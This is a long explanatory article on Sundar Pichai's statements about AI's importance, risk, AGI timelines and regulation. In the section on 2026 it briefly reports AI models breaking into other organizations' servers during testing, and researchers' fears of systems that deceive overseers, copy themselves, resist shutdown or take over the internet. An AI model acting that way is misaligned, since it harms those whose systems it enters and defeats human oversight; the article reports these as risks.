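# Sundar Pichai's public statements on AI risk and regulation

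## Pichai's role at Google and his comparison of AI with fire

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He grew up in Chennai, in southern India, trained as a materials engineer and joined Google in 2004, where he worked on products such as the Chrome browser. He has led Google since 2015. He also took over Alphabet in December 2019, when the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their day-to-day roles, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). He has spoken publicly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least January 2018, and has repeatedly said in interviews since then that AI is more profound than electricity or fire.

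Pichai makes many of Google's largest decisions on AI. In 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had caught the company off guard, he announced the merger of its two AI research groups into Google DeepMind, according to a news report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext. In his own account of that period, summarized by the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026), he compared the merger to making one department out of Stanford and MIT. He also said that he set up and ran weekly reviews of AI products, and that nothing shipped to users without them. By October 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were compiling figures for him on how each part of Google used its computing resources, but he and other managers still decided how to allocate those resources, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊：AI智能体的优势，是每周7天、每天24小时不间断工作* (2026), which relays a Business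 Insider story.

Pichai now oversees Google DeepMind's research without another chief executive in between. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, stepped down as head of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai but does not have the title of chief executive, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

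Pichai's statements about how much AI matters are evidence of Google's policy because, as chief executive, he can act on them. According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he told the Big Technology Podcast in October 2026 that Google first secures enough computing power to stay among the leaders in AI, and that its cloud business gives up short-term revenue as a result.

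Pichai's comparison is also corporate communication. 鲍, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, estimates Google's 2026 spending on AI data centers and equipment at about $200 billion. Shareholders will accept that spending more readily if they think AI is more important than electricity, rather than just a promising line of software. They also react to small things. In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, published in April, Prakash (2023) recalled that a factual error in a public demonstration of Bard, Google's chatbot, wiped $100 billion off the company's market value. The next day, Fortune published a newsletter by Fordyce (2023), *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*.

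Ranking AI above fire does Google no harm, so it seems sensible to give more weight to remarks that are awkward for Pichai. In May 2026, for example, an interviewer showed him a Google search result, and he conceded that it was "probably more opinionated than it should be", PPC Land reports.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts across most fields of intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

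Definitions of AGI vary, and Pichai tends to avoid committing to one. 鲍 defines it as performance at or above human level on most economically valuable tasks. On The Verge's podcast Decoder in May 2026, Pichai said that he and Hassabis mean a system that can do the wide range of mental work people do, about as well as they do it, and that Google was preparing a formal statement. He also played down the term, saying that in three years' time "whether you and I call it AGI or not doesn't matter", since the systems will be very powerful either way. PPC Land reported both remarks.

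### The town hall of January 2018

Pichai's earliest known public comparison of AI with fire dates from 19 January 2018, when he appeared in San Francisco with Susan Wojcicki, then the chief executive of YouTube. Morris (2018) reported the next day, in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*, that the cable channel MSNBC and the technology news site Recode hosted the event together. MSNBC planned to broadcast it on 26 January, according to Android Authority.

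Pichai compared AI with fire after the hosts asked whether people should be scared of AI getting out of control and endangering jobs or even humanity. The segment had opened with a clip of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Media Marketing, Pichai began cheerfully, pointing out that people already use AI when they translate with Google or search their photos for pictures of hugs. He then turned serious, calling AI "one of the most important things humanity is working on" and, searching for a comparison, more profound than electricity or fire. "It's fair to be worried about AI," he added.

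Kara Swisher of Recode, one of the two moderators, said she thought fire was pretty good. "Well, it kills people, too," Pichai answered. He said people had learned to harness fire for their benefit, but "we had to overcome its downsides, too". He argued that AI is important and that "we have to be concerned about it". Gizmodo printed this exchange the following month. RCR Wireless' *Google CEO compares AI to electricity and fire* includes another sentence from the same answer, in which Pichai welcomes the concern: "That's how humanity solves things."

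So the original answer contained about as much warning as praise, but the line is also quoted without the warning. In June 2026, *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it to TechRadar readers as a reminder that AI is a critical resource in the modern world.

### Later versions

Pichai repeated the comparison within the week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 24 January 2018. He called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", again put it above electricity and fire, and said that with any technology one must learn to "harness the benefits while minimising the downsides". The forum's report, *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018), contrasted his optimism with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could wipe out mankind. To support his optimism, Pichai recalled that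 his family had waited five years for a telephone when he was a child, and that it changed their lives.

Pichai was in Davos again on 22 January 2020, two days after he argued for regulation in a Financial Times op-ed. He called AI "one of the most profound things we're working on as humanity" and added a second comparison to the one with fire, saying "AI is no different from the climate." He told Bloomberg that no country or group of countries can make AI safe by itself. The two comparisons differ somewhat because controlling the climate requires countries to cooperate, whereas a village can control its own fires whatever the next village does.

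Pichai repeated his comparison of AI with fire on 16 April 2023, in an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, a few weeks after Google had opened the waiting list for Bard. This time he said AI was more profound than fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past". He suggested a reason, saying that the technology "gets to the essence of what intelligence is, what humanity is". Prakash remarked that Pichai had been saying the same thing for five years.

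In June 2025, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he stood by his earlier claim, saying, "So, I have to back myself." He remembered saying in 2017 or 2018 that AI is "the most profound technology humanity will ever work on", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He had made a weaker claim at the town hall, where he called AI one of several important things and made no claim about the rest of human history. The claim has varied in strength over the years. The 2018 Davos version was already close to a superlative, and the 2020 one was weaker.

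By 2026 Pichai sometimes ranked AI above other technologies without comparing it with fire. PPC Land paraphrased him as saying on Decoder that May that the public needs a voice in how democratic societies deploy the most consequential technology of the era. He went a little further on the Big Technology Podcast in October, describing the "early stages of the most consequential technology ever". *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) presents that line as his framing of the whole moment.

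### The reason he gave in 2025

Pichai's conversation with Fridman is the best source for an argument rather than an assertion. Fridman asked him to rank the inventions of the last 12,000 years by how much each had multiplied human productivity, and to say whether AI might come first in a history written a thousand years from now. The question made productivity the measure of "profound", a word that had lacked one until then.

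Pichai began by wondering whether he was overrating AI, as sports fans do when they call the current player the greatest of all time. He had not lived through the earlier breakthroughs. Before an operation two years earlier, he had thought about people who went through surgery without anesthesia, and at the time anesthesia had seemed to him the greatest invention of all.

He then argued "from first principles" that AI will be bigger than fire or electricity. He said it is progressing very fast and "it's not clear what the ceiling is". He singled out its ability to improve itself recursively as unique. He also said it is the first technology that will "dramatically accelerate creation itself", because it can build new things and achieve things on its own. Fire and electricity made people more productive but could not improve themselves. If AI does improve itself, its effects will speed up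 further effects, so it would almost by definition rank first in total productivity.

Much therefore depends on how far AI's self-improvement has gone. Pichai used the present tense with Fridman ("It's recursively self-improving, it's capable of that"), then agreed when Fridman described superhuman AI research as something that may or may not come. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, was more careful in an August 2026 speech reported by 鲍. Sekhon said companies already use models to help design parts of other models, much as engineers once used steam engines to make the next steam engines, but a model that redesigns itself from top to bottom was still far off. In October 2026, according to 龙, Pichai himself said that agents and human researchers were advancing the work together and that a runaway end state remained distant. The argument for ranking AI first is thus a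 forecast. Anyone can observe the fast progress today, but not knowing the ceiling is a reason to consider a wide range of outcomes more than to expect a high one.

Pichai found it "inspiring, a little bit unsettling, as a human" to watch Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo start out clueless and improve over a single day, or to look at the output of the video model Veo 3 when its training was 30% and then 60% complete. He hoped that humans would always stay "in the loop", meaning that people would keep supervising such research.

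### Two claims in one comparison

The comparison with fire combines two claims, that AI's effects will be very large and that people can master its harms as they mastered those of fire. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Hawking more or less did.

In February 2018, Gizmodo called Pichai's claim about the scale of AI's importance "pretty damn absurd". Its writer argued that AI runs on servers, which need electricity, and that AI was still in its infancy, with its power to save or damn anyone "in the realm of fantasy". The first objection is weak because an invention can become more important than one it depends on, as the printing press did with metalworking. The second was fair in 2018 but is much less convincing now. By May 2026, some of Google's engineers were directing whole teams of AI agents, according to Pichai's remarks in PPC Land.

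Gizmodo's other, stronger complaint concerns safety. It noted that fire and electricity are natural phenomena that people harnessed, whereas companies manufacture AI, and said Pichai sounded "a little ridiculous" worrying about a danger that his own company was working to bring closer. Gizmodo meant this mostly as a charge of arrogance, but it also exposes a real gap in the analogy, because Pichai helps set the pace of AI, while nobody set the pace at which fire appeared. In his August 2026 message to staff, he wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", though he added that there had "never been a more important moment to shape the future of AGI", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

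A deeper problem with the comparison is that Pichai ranks AI above fire because AI can improve itself and achieve things on its own, and both abilities make fire a poor guide to controlling it. Fire has no aims, and it stayed the same while people spent a very long time learning how it behaves. By 2018, as RCR Wireless summarizes it, Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that intelligent machines might break with their inventors and pursue interests of their own. Experience with fire offers no lesson about that danger. People also never mastered fire completely. It still kills, as Pichai told Swisher, and societies tolerate the losses because each one is limited, whereas a catastrophe that ended civilization would leave nobody to learn from it.

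In 2018 Pichai said that people solve the problem because they get concerned about it, and he has never said that mastery comes by itself. When Fridman raised p(doom) in 2025, he similarly argued that a high risk would unite humanity against it. On this reading, fire is an example of a dangerous thing that people learned to live with. It gives some grounds for hope, but not for expecting people to learn fast enough to keep up with a technology that changes as quickly as he says AI does. He also told Fridman a longer version of his telephone story, in which a five-minute call replaced two-hour trips to a hospital for blood test results. The story is good evidence of what a new technology can do for a family that lacks it, but not of how people bring a dangerous one under control.

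### Main statements by date

| Date | Occasion | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2018 | Town hall with MSNBC and Recode | AI is more profound than electricity or fire, and worry about it is fair |
| 24 January 2018 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Countries should work together to demilitarize AI |
| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google should hold its own AI work to published rules |
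| 20 January 2020 | Op-ed in the Financial Times | Governments need to regulate AI |
| 22 January 2020 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI safety, like the climate, needs a global framework |
| 16 April 2023 | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Harmful deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos of people) must have legal consequences |
| June 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | AI's impact will far surpass that of earlier inventions; he is optimistic about p(doom) |
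| May 2026 | Decoder, The Verge | Public anxiety about AI makes sense, and the public needs a voice |
| 5 August 2026 | Message to Google staff | Google must accelerate, at a decisive moment for shaping AGI |
| October 2026 | Big Technology Podcast | Frontier models come first; runaway self-improvement is still distant |

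## How dangerous Pichai thinks AI is

Pichai thinks AI could do very serious harm, but that people will probably prevent the worst of it. He explained this view most fully in two interviews, with *60 Minutes* in April 2023 and with Lex Fridman in June 2025. On *60 Minutes* he talked about fake videos, lost jobs and software that its makers do not fully understand. Fridman asked him whether AI might end civilization.

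### The *60 Minutes* interview

The correspondent, Scott Pelley, asked whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai was inclined to say no, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology evolves and "there seems to be a mismatch". But he had never seen so many people worry about a technology so early on, and this made him optimistic, according to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*. Hassabis, on the same program, did not think the pace of change would outstrip people's ability to adapt, and pointed out how easily they had taken to smartphones.

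Pichai expected AI to make disinformation a much bigger problem. He said anyone would easily be able to make a video of Pelley or Pichai saying something he had never said, and that on a societal scale such videos "can cause a lot of harm". The narrator paraphrased him as calling for economic regulation, treaties, and laws to punish abuse, which would presumably include harmful deepfakes.

Pichai expected AI to disrupt the jobs of knowledge workers, among whom the narrator counted writers, accountants, architects and software engineers. Pichai himself gave a milder example, saying that in five to ten years a radiologist with a hundred cases to read might have an AI collaborator that picks out the most serious ones first.

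Bard recommended five economics books to James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, but none of them existed. Pichai said all models made such errors, nobody had solved the problem, and experts were debating whether anyone could. He also said people in the field call part of the technology a "black box" because they cannot quite tell why a model gave a particular answer or got something wrong. When Pelley asked why Google had released it to the public despite this, Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

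Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called that reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it does not understand, and companies do not release human minds. Her objection seems right. Our ignorance about brains does not make a poorly understood product safer, and if anything, not understanding the product is a reason for more caution.

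Bender and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell also attacked the program's claim that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. The narrator's example was a Google model that had adapted to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". Manyika said that after very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-lead of its Ethical AI team, answered that the model had most likely trained on Bengali. Bender asked how anyone could test a claim about all of a language. Pichai did not make the Bengali claim himself, but his black box remark came straight after it in the broadcast, which made the model seem more mysterious than it probably was. The remark holds up without the example, because engineers can know exactly what text went into a model and still be unable to explain why it produced a given sentence.

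Pichai had a better defense of releasing Bard. Google had launched it as a limited experiment and was holding back more capable versions for testing, and he thought early exposure would help people "process what's happening" and start a debate. Bender replied that real humility would rule out releasing untested systems and expecting the world to deal with them.

The dangers Pichai described in the broadcast did not include extinction. The narrator summarized his view by saying that AI will be as good or as evil as human nature allows, which places the danger mainly in the people who use it.

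### The p(doom) answer

Fridman asked about p(doom) in June 2025. He put his own figure at about 10% and wanted to know Pichai's.

Pichai gave no number for p(doom). He said he had always felt that people must think actively about the risks of AI and work "very, very hard" to harness it. A large organization can achieve almost anything if its leaders align everyone's incentives, he said, but it is very hard to organize all of humanity that way. He argued that if p(doom) were high, everyone would at some point want to lower it, and humanity would make more progress against it. He called this "a self-modulating aspect". He was therefore optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and he had a lot of faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment".

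That quotation follows the Lex Fridman Podcast's transcript of the main conversation. The episode also opens with a short excerpt of the same answer, transcribed as "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Read literally, this means nearly the opposite. Most likely, Pichai began one sentence ("that doesn't mean"), dropped it and started another ("I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high"). The rest of the answer supports the version in the main conversation, because he expresses faith in humanity's ability to meet the risk, which he would have little reason to do if he thought the risk was small.

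Pichai gave no figure, but his answer made headlines anyway. In *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, Okemwa wrote for Windows Central that Pichai considered that probability "pretty high" and was counting on humanity to rally against an "imminent catastrophe". Pichai had not called anything imminent. Okemwa took the quotation from Axios, whose version has an ellipsis just where the two transcripts differ. The headline also treats the "underlying risk" that Pichai called high as p(doom). He seems to have meant the danger before people respond to it, whereas p(doom) is normally the chance of disaster after taking their actions into account, and he was optimistic about that.

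### How much the response has to achieve

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The numbers here are illustrative and not Pichai's. Suppose the underlying risk is 30%, and that a united response would remove 90% of it if it came in time, and none of it otherwise. The remaining risk is then

30% × (1 − 0.9 × the chance of responding in time).

If the chance that the response comes in time is 80%, the remaining risk is 8.4%. At 30% it is 21.9%, and even at 100% it is 3%. Pichai's optimism therefore depends mostly on timing and on how well the response works, and he gave Fridman no estimate of either. Halving the underlying risk in advance would halve the remaining risk however well people respond later, so even someone optimistic about the response has good reason to work on the risk now.

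A further problem with the word "self-modulating" is that people react to the danger they perceive, which may be far from the real danger. If they come to believe that humanity always rises to the occasion, they will be slower to do so. Reassurance from someone in Pichai's position could therefore weaken the mechanism he relies on.

### The argument in 2026

A high risk can unite humanity only if people see the danger and believe in it, have time to act, and get rivals to act together. Events in 2026 tested each of these conditions in some way.

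In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported more than 110 million views for a September resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

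Researchers at Google and Anthropic warned of a deadly threat to humanity and asked for limits, but President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI może zgotować koniec ludzkości. Trump uznał obawy ekspertów za mistyfikację*. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggested in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the heads of AI companies may back a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but added that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

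Whether a response will come in time is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Pichai thinks runaway self-improvement is still distant, which would leave more time. But he had also told Pelley that institutions adapt more slowly than AI evolves, and if that continues, a timely response is much less likely.

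The record on cooperation is mixed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, and that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC7 reported. Days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown. Beijing criticized Amodei's call to curb China's AI development. But before the end of the month, Pichai and other technology executives signed a White House accord that requires their companies to keep internal controls, submit to outside audits and have their boards scrutinize the work, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026).

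This accord is probably the best evidence for Pichai's optimism. Fierce competitors agreed on common safety measures less than three weeks after Amodei's warning, without a catastrophe forcing them to. But the accord falls far short of humanity uniting, because audits and controls do not by themselves slow anyone down and it does not bind their Chinese rivals.

The best objection is that the most serious danger might give no usable warning. Researchers' fears, according to Axios, include a system autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Such a system would hide the evidence that is supposed to bring people together. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment chief, who joined its board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could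 then die. Humanity often rises to a challenge after the first disaster, but in Christiano's scenario there would be no second attempt. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this objection somewhat, because they were early, survivable and public. It is encouraging that some failures come with warning, but that doesn't establish that the worst one would.

Fridman offered Pichai another reason for hope. He suggested that AI might save civilization from other threats, so p(doom) with AI should be compared with p(doom) without it. Pichai agreed. This comparison is relevant to whether to build AI at all, but less relevant to how fast to build it, because a world that developed AI more slowly could still use it against those threats later.

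### Other leaders' estimates

Several prominent people have given the number that Pichai did not. Axios collected most of these figures.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman, podcaster | About 10% | AI destroying human civilization |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk | As high as 20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
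| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Sundar Pichai | No figure | Underlying risk "actually pretty high" |

Amodei's figure is the largest, but he may not be the most pessimistic, since a future can go really badly without human extinction. Hubinger's figure has a deadline, which makes it more alarming than a similar figure for all time. Pichai's phrase, "pretty high", is hard to compare with these figures. Axios notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. By that everyday standard even 2% is pretty high, so Pichai's estimate may be far below Hinton's or well above it.

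In May 2023, a month after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis signed it, but Pichai appears not to have. This is weak evidence about what he believes, because the head of a listed company has other reasons not to sign, but it fits his habit of letting others use the starkest language.

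### When he expects AGI

Pichai told Fridman that AGI would probably arrive "slightly after" 2030. He preferred to call the AI of 2025 "artificial jagged intelligence", because it made dramatic progress but still failed at trivial tasks such as counting the r's in "strawberry". He felt more strongly about the consequences than the date, and said that by 2030 people would be dealing "in a big way" with both the good and the bad effects of AI, whatever they called it.

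He returned to the subject in an interview with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in an episode dated 22 May 2026 (*Our Field Trip to Google I/O*, 2026). He could not say whether AGI was three to five or five to ten years away, but progress over the previous year or two had made him feel it was "on the closer side" (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). Three to five years from then is 2029 to 2031, so his forecast had moved only a little, if at all. Pichai said Hassabis expected AGI by around 2030.

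The hosts had noticed that Hassabis said "AGI" in that week's Google keynote and Pichai did not. Pichai explained that someone who runs such a large company has duties to the public, and that his choice of words "might be different than other people". This suggests that his mild public wording about AI, and perhaps about its dangers, partly reflects his job.

### Jobs, trust and public anxiety

In a November 2025 BBC interview, Pichai said he expected AI to be able to perform "complex" tasks over the following 12 months, and that a chief executive's job might be "one of the easier things" for it to do one day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said AI would change some jobs and hit others, and that "we will have to work through societal disruption". *As AI wipes jobs* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that he still would not change the advice parents give their children about careers. He said teachers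 and doctors would still exist, and those who learned to use AI would do better.

Pichai also said during this period that no company would be "immune" if an investment bubble in AI burst, according to Xony's *Sundar Pichai on Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The remark was about money, but it is easy to mistake for a prediction of doom when quoted alone.

On Hard Fork he made a fuller case for optimism about work. He said he has had many more medical scans than his father ever did, each with ten times the information. He expected that growth to continue, so radiologists would need AI just to keep up. He rejected "overly deterministic dire scenarios" about jobs. The radiology example supports his optimism because demand for scans grew along with the ability to make them. Where demand for a service is roughly fixed, faster tools may mean fewer workers.

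He was also cautious about how far people should trust AI agents. He compared them with self-driving cars, whose passengers agreed to sit in the back seat only after the companies had moved gradually. He said that one unexpected action could discourage users and that attackers can hack these systems.

The hosts told him about a New York Times poll in which about 16% of people called AI mostly good and 35% mostly bad. Pichai said he would be surprised if people were not anxious, since humans had not evolved to process so much change. He wanted the industry to do more to show the benefits. But he called the debate healthy, because in a democracy citizens who are engaged and make their preferences known are "what causes action in society". He had made a similar point to Pelley in 2023 and relied on the same idea when Fridman asked about extinction.

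Pichai's next large audience was Stanford's class of 2026, some of whom were entering the job market that the hosts had asked him about. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google's Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford* that he sidestepped AI in his commencement speech that June, and that the students who walked out were protesting Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

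## What he asks governments to do

Pichai wants governments to regulate AI in proportion to its risks, mostly through existing laws, and to coordinate their rules with one another. He first made the case at length in an op-ed that the Financial Times published online on 19 January 2020. His position has changed little since then, though his worries have shifted. In 2020 he addressed European officials who were about to draft a broad AI law. By late 2025 he was complaining about the number of AI bills in American state legislatures.

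### The 2020 op-ed

In *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, Pichai (2020) argued that companies "cannot just build promising new technology and let market forces decide" how people use it. He cited the internal combustion engine, which let people travel further but caused more accidents, and the internet, which spread misinformation along with information. He did not explain why markets fall short, but one possible reason is that cars hit pedestrians who had no part in the sale, so neither the buyer nor the maker has enough reason to pay for their safety. Rules can also come late, as they did for cars, which had no national safety standards in the United States until the 1960s.

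Pichai wrote that he had no doubt AI needed regulation, and that the only question was how. In his view, good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. They would also be proportionate, weighing potential harms, "especially in high-risk areas", against social opportunities.

Pichai wanted the details of AI regulation to differ by sector. He thought that existing rules for medical devices were a good starting point for AI-assisted heart monitors, but that governments would have to write new ones for self-driving cars. This approach works well when the danger lies in a particular use, but less well for a general-purpose model, because hospitals, banks and criminals can all use it.

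He also thought that Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could serve as a strong foundation for AI regulation. That is sensible for facial recognition, which depends on personal data. The GDPR offers much less protection against a model that can break into computers, but few people were worried about that in 2020.

Finally, he wanted countries to align their rules, which he said would first require agreement on core values. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) identified alignment, rather than a patchwork of laws around the world, as one of his top priorities. Aligned rules are convenient for a company that sells everywhere, but they also benefit the public, because a dangerous product can cross borders from the country with the weakest rules. However, agreeing on values first may take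 countries a long time.

Critics complained that the op-ed lacked specifics, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Pichai indeed proposed no regulator, penalties or particular ban. He ended by writing that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so". TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) replied that endangering billions of lives would be a bigger risk. Pichai's statement is hard to reconcile with his comment to Fridman five years later that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

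### Brussels and facial recognition

The day after the op-ed went online, Pichai spoke in Brussels at an event held by the economic think tank Bruegel. *A.I. needs to be regulated* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported that he called alignment between American and European rules "critical". On the same trip he was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's competition chief, who had fined Google more than 8 billion euros and was now also overseeing the plans for an AI law.

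A draft of those plans included a moratorium on facial recognition, according to City AM's *Google boss calls for temporary ban on facial recognition technology*. Pichai said governments should tackle the technology "sooner rather than later". The Japan Times (2020) quoted him as saying this "can be immediate but maybe there's a waiting period" while people consider the uses of the technology. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was less receptive and compared a ban to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do.

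News reports said that Pichai had backed the ban. His words were more tentative, but he was plainly more open to a ban than Smith was. The American Civil Liberties Union also took him to be in favor. In a statement, the ACLU said he was right and called on the United States to halt police use of the technology immediately.

A moratorium would have cost Google relatively little, because it had already chosen not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service. TNW pointed out that Amazon, Palantir and Microsoft were well ahead of Google in surveillance, and suspected Pichai of wanting governments to regulate his competitors. He may have had that motive, but it does not make the policy bad, and the ACLU wanted a pause for reasons unrelated to Google's sales. The European Commission dropped the moratorium from the white paper it published the following month.

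### Google's AI principles as a model

In his op-ed, Pichai cited Google's AI principles as an example and urged every company developing AI to adopt something similar. He had published them in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage. The principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google could still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

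Pichai wrote in 2020 that "principles that remain on paper are meaningless." He said Google had therefore begun to test AI decisions for fairness and to commission independent human-rights assessments of new products. Google had also set up an outside ethics board in 2019 but closed it less than two weeks later after a controversy over its members, according to Global Government Forum's *Google CEO calls for AI regulation* (2020).

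In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included pledges on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and Manyika, not Pichai, announced the change. They cited global competition for AI leadership and an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

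Pichai had offered Google's ban on mass surveillance as a reason to trust its approach, and the ban lasted less than seven years. Dropping a pledge not to build weapons is different from building them, and there is a serious case for democracies having good military AI. But the revision is a better argument for regulation than anything in the op-ed, because it shows that a company can withdraw its own rules with a blog post when competition gets harder, which is when people most need those rules.

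### The 2023 op-ed

In April 2023, Pichai said on *60 Minutes* that there should be laws against harmful deepfakes. A month later he wrote in the Financial Times again, in a piece reprinted in Today in the Markets' *Google CEO*. He argued that the race to build AI responsibly mattered more than the race between companies. He repeated that AI was too important not to regulate, and added that it was "too important not to regulate well".

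The new phrase left him free to object to particular laws. Europe's AI Act was then nearing a vote in the European Parliament, and Pichai asked the United States and Europe to create "robust, pro-innovation frameworks" together. He again said that existing rules were useful and that legislators might not need to start from scratch, but he no longer mentioned the GDPR.

His best example of restraint was the Universal Translator, an experimental Google service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lip movements to the new words. Because the same technique could produce convincing deepfakes, Google gave access only to authorized partners, though no law required it to. Pichai wrote that such care was especially important where regulations were still evolving, but a less careful company could have released the same tool to everyone.

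### The Senate forum of September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Pichai took part in the first AI Insight Forum, a private meeting where technology executives and others advised the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted it with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, and more than 60 senators attended. The other guests included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Bill Gates, leaders of labor unions and civil rights groups, and Deborah Raji, a researcher who studies algorithmic bias.

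Each guest spoke for three minutes, according to Fortune's *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023), and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. Miller (2023) noted in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that the other senators could not ask questions. The only question on record came from Schumer, who asked whether AI regulation required the government's involvement. Everyone in the room raised a hand, according to his remarks in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Schumer learned little from such a broad question, because the executives disagreed as soon as the discussion reached specifics such as licensing, which some companies favored and IBM's chief executive opposed.

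In his prepared remarks, Pichai asked Congress to support innovation (for example, by funding research and letting in talented immigrants), get the government to use more AI, apply AI to big problems such as detecting cancer, and help workers through the transition, according to NBC Bay Area. None of these four requests would restrict AI companies. *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge 'Getting This Right'* (Kang, 2023) similarly reported that he highlighted AI's potential in health and energy, while Musk warned of risks to civilization. Outside the meeting, Pichai said that government had a role in "building the right safeguards" but declined to go into specifics.

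Senators from both parties criticized the closed-door meeting. Josh Hawley, a Republican, skipped what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, called the format a terrible precedent. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public.

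Schumer held eight more forums that autumn. Pichai is listed as attending only the first forum, with Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Other Google employees attended the sessions on high-impact uses and on elections.

The four senators, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, then published a policy roadmap that covered most of what Pichai had asked for. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development, easier immigration for skilled scientists and engineers, simpler government purchasing of AI, and more training for workers. Many other participants wanted the same things, so Pichai cannot take much of the credit. The senators were more hesitant about safeguards. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring companies to test a model before release, but did not propose such a requirement themselves.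 Schumer had expected legislation within months, but almost three years later Walker was still talking about the need to "break the stalemate".

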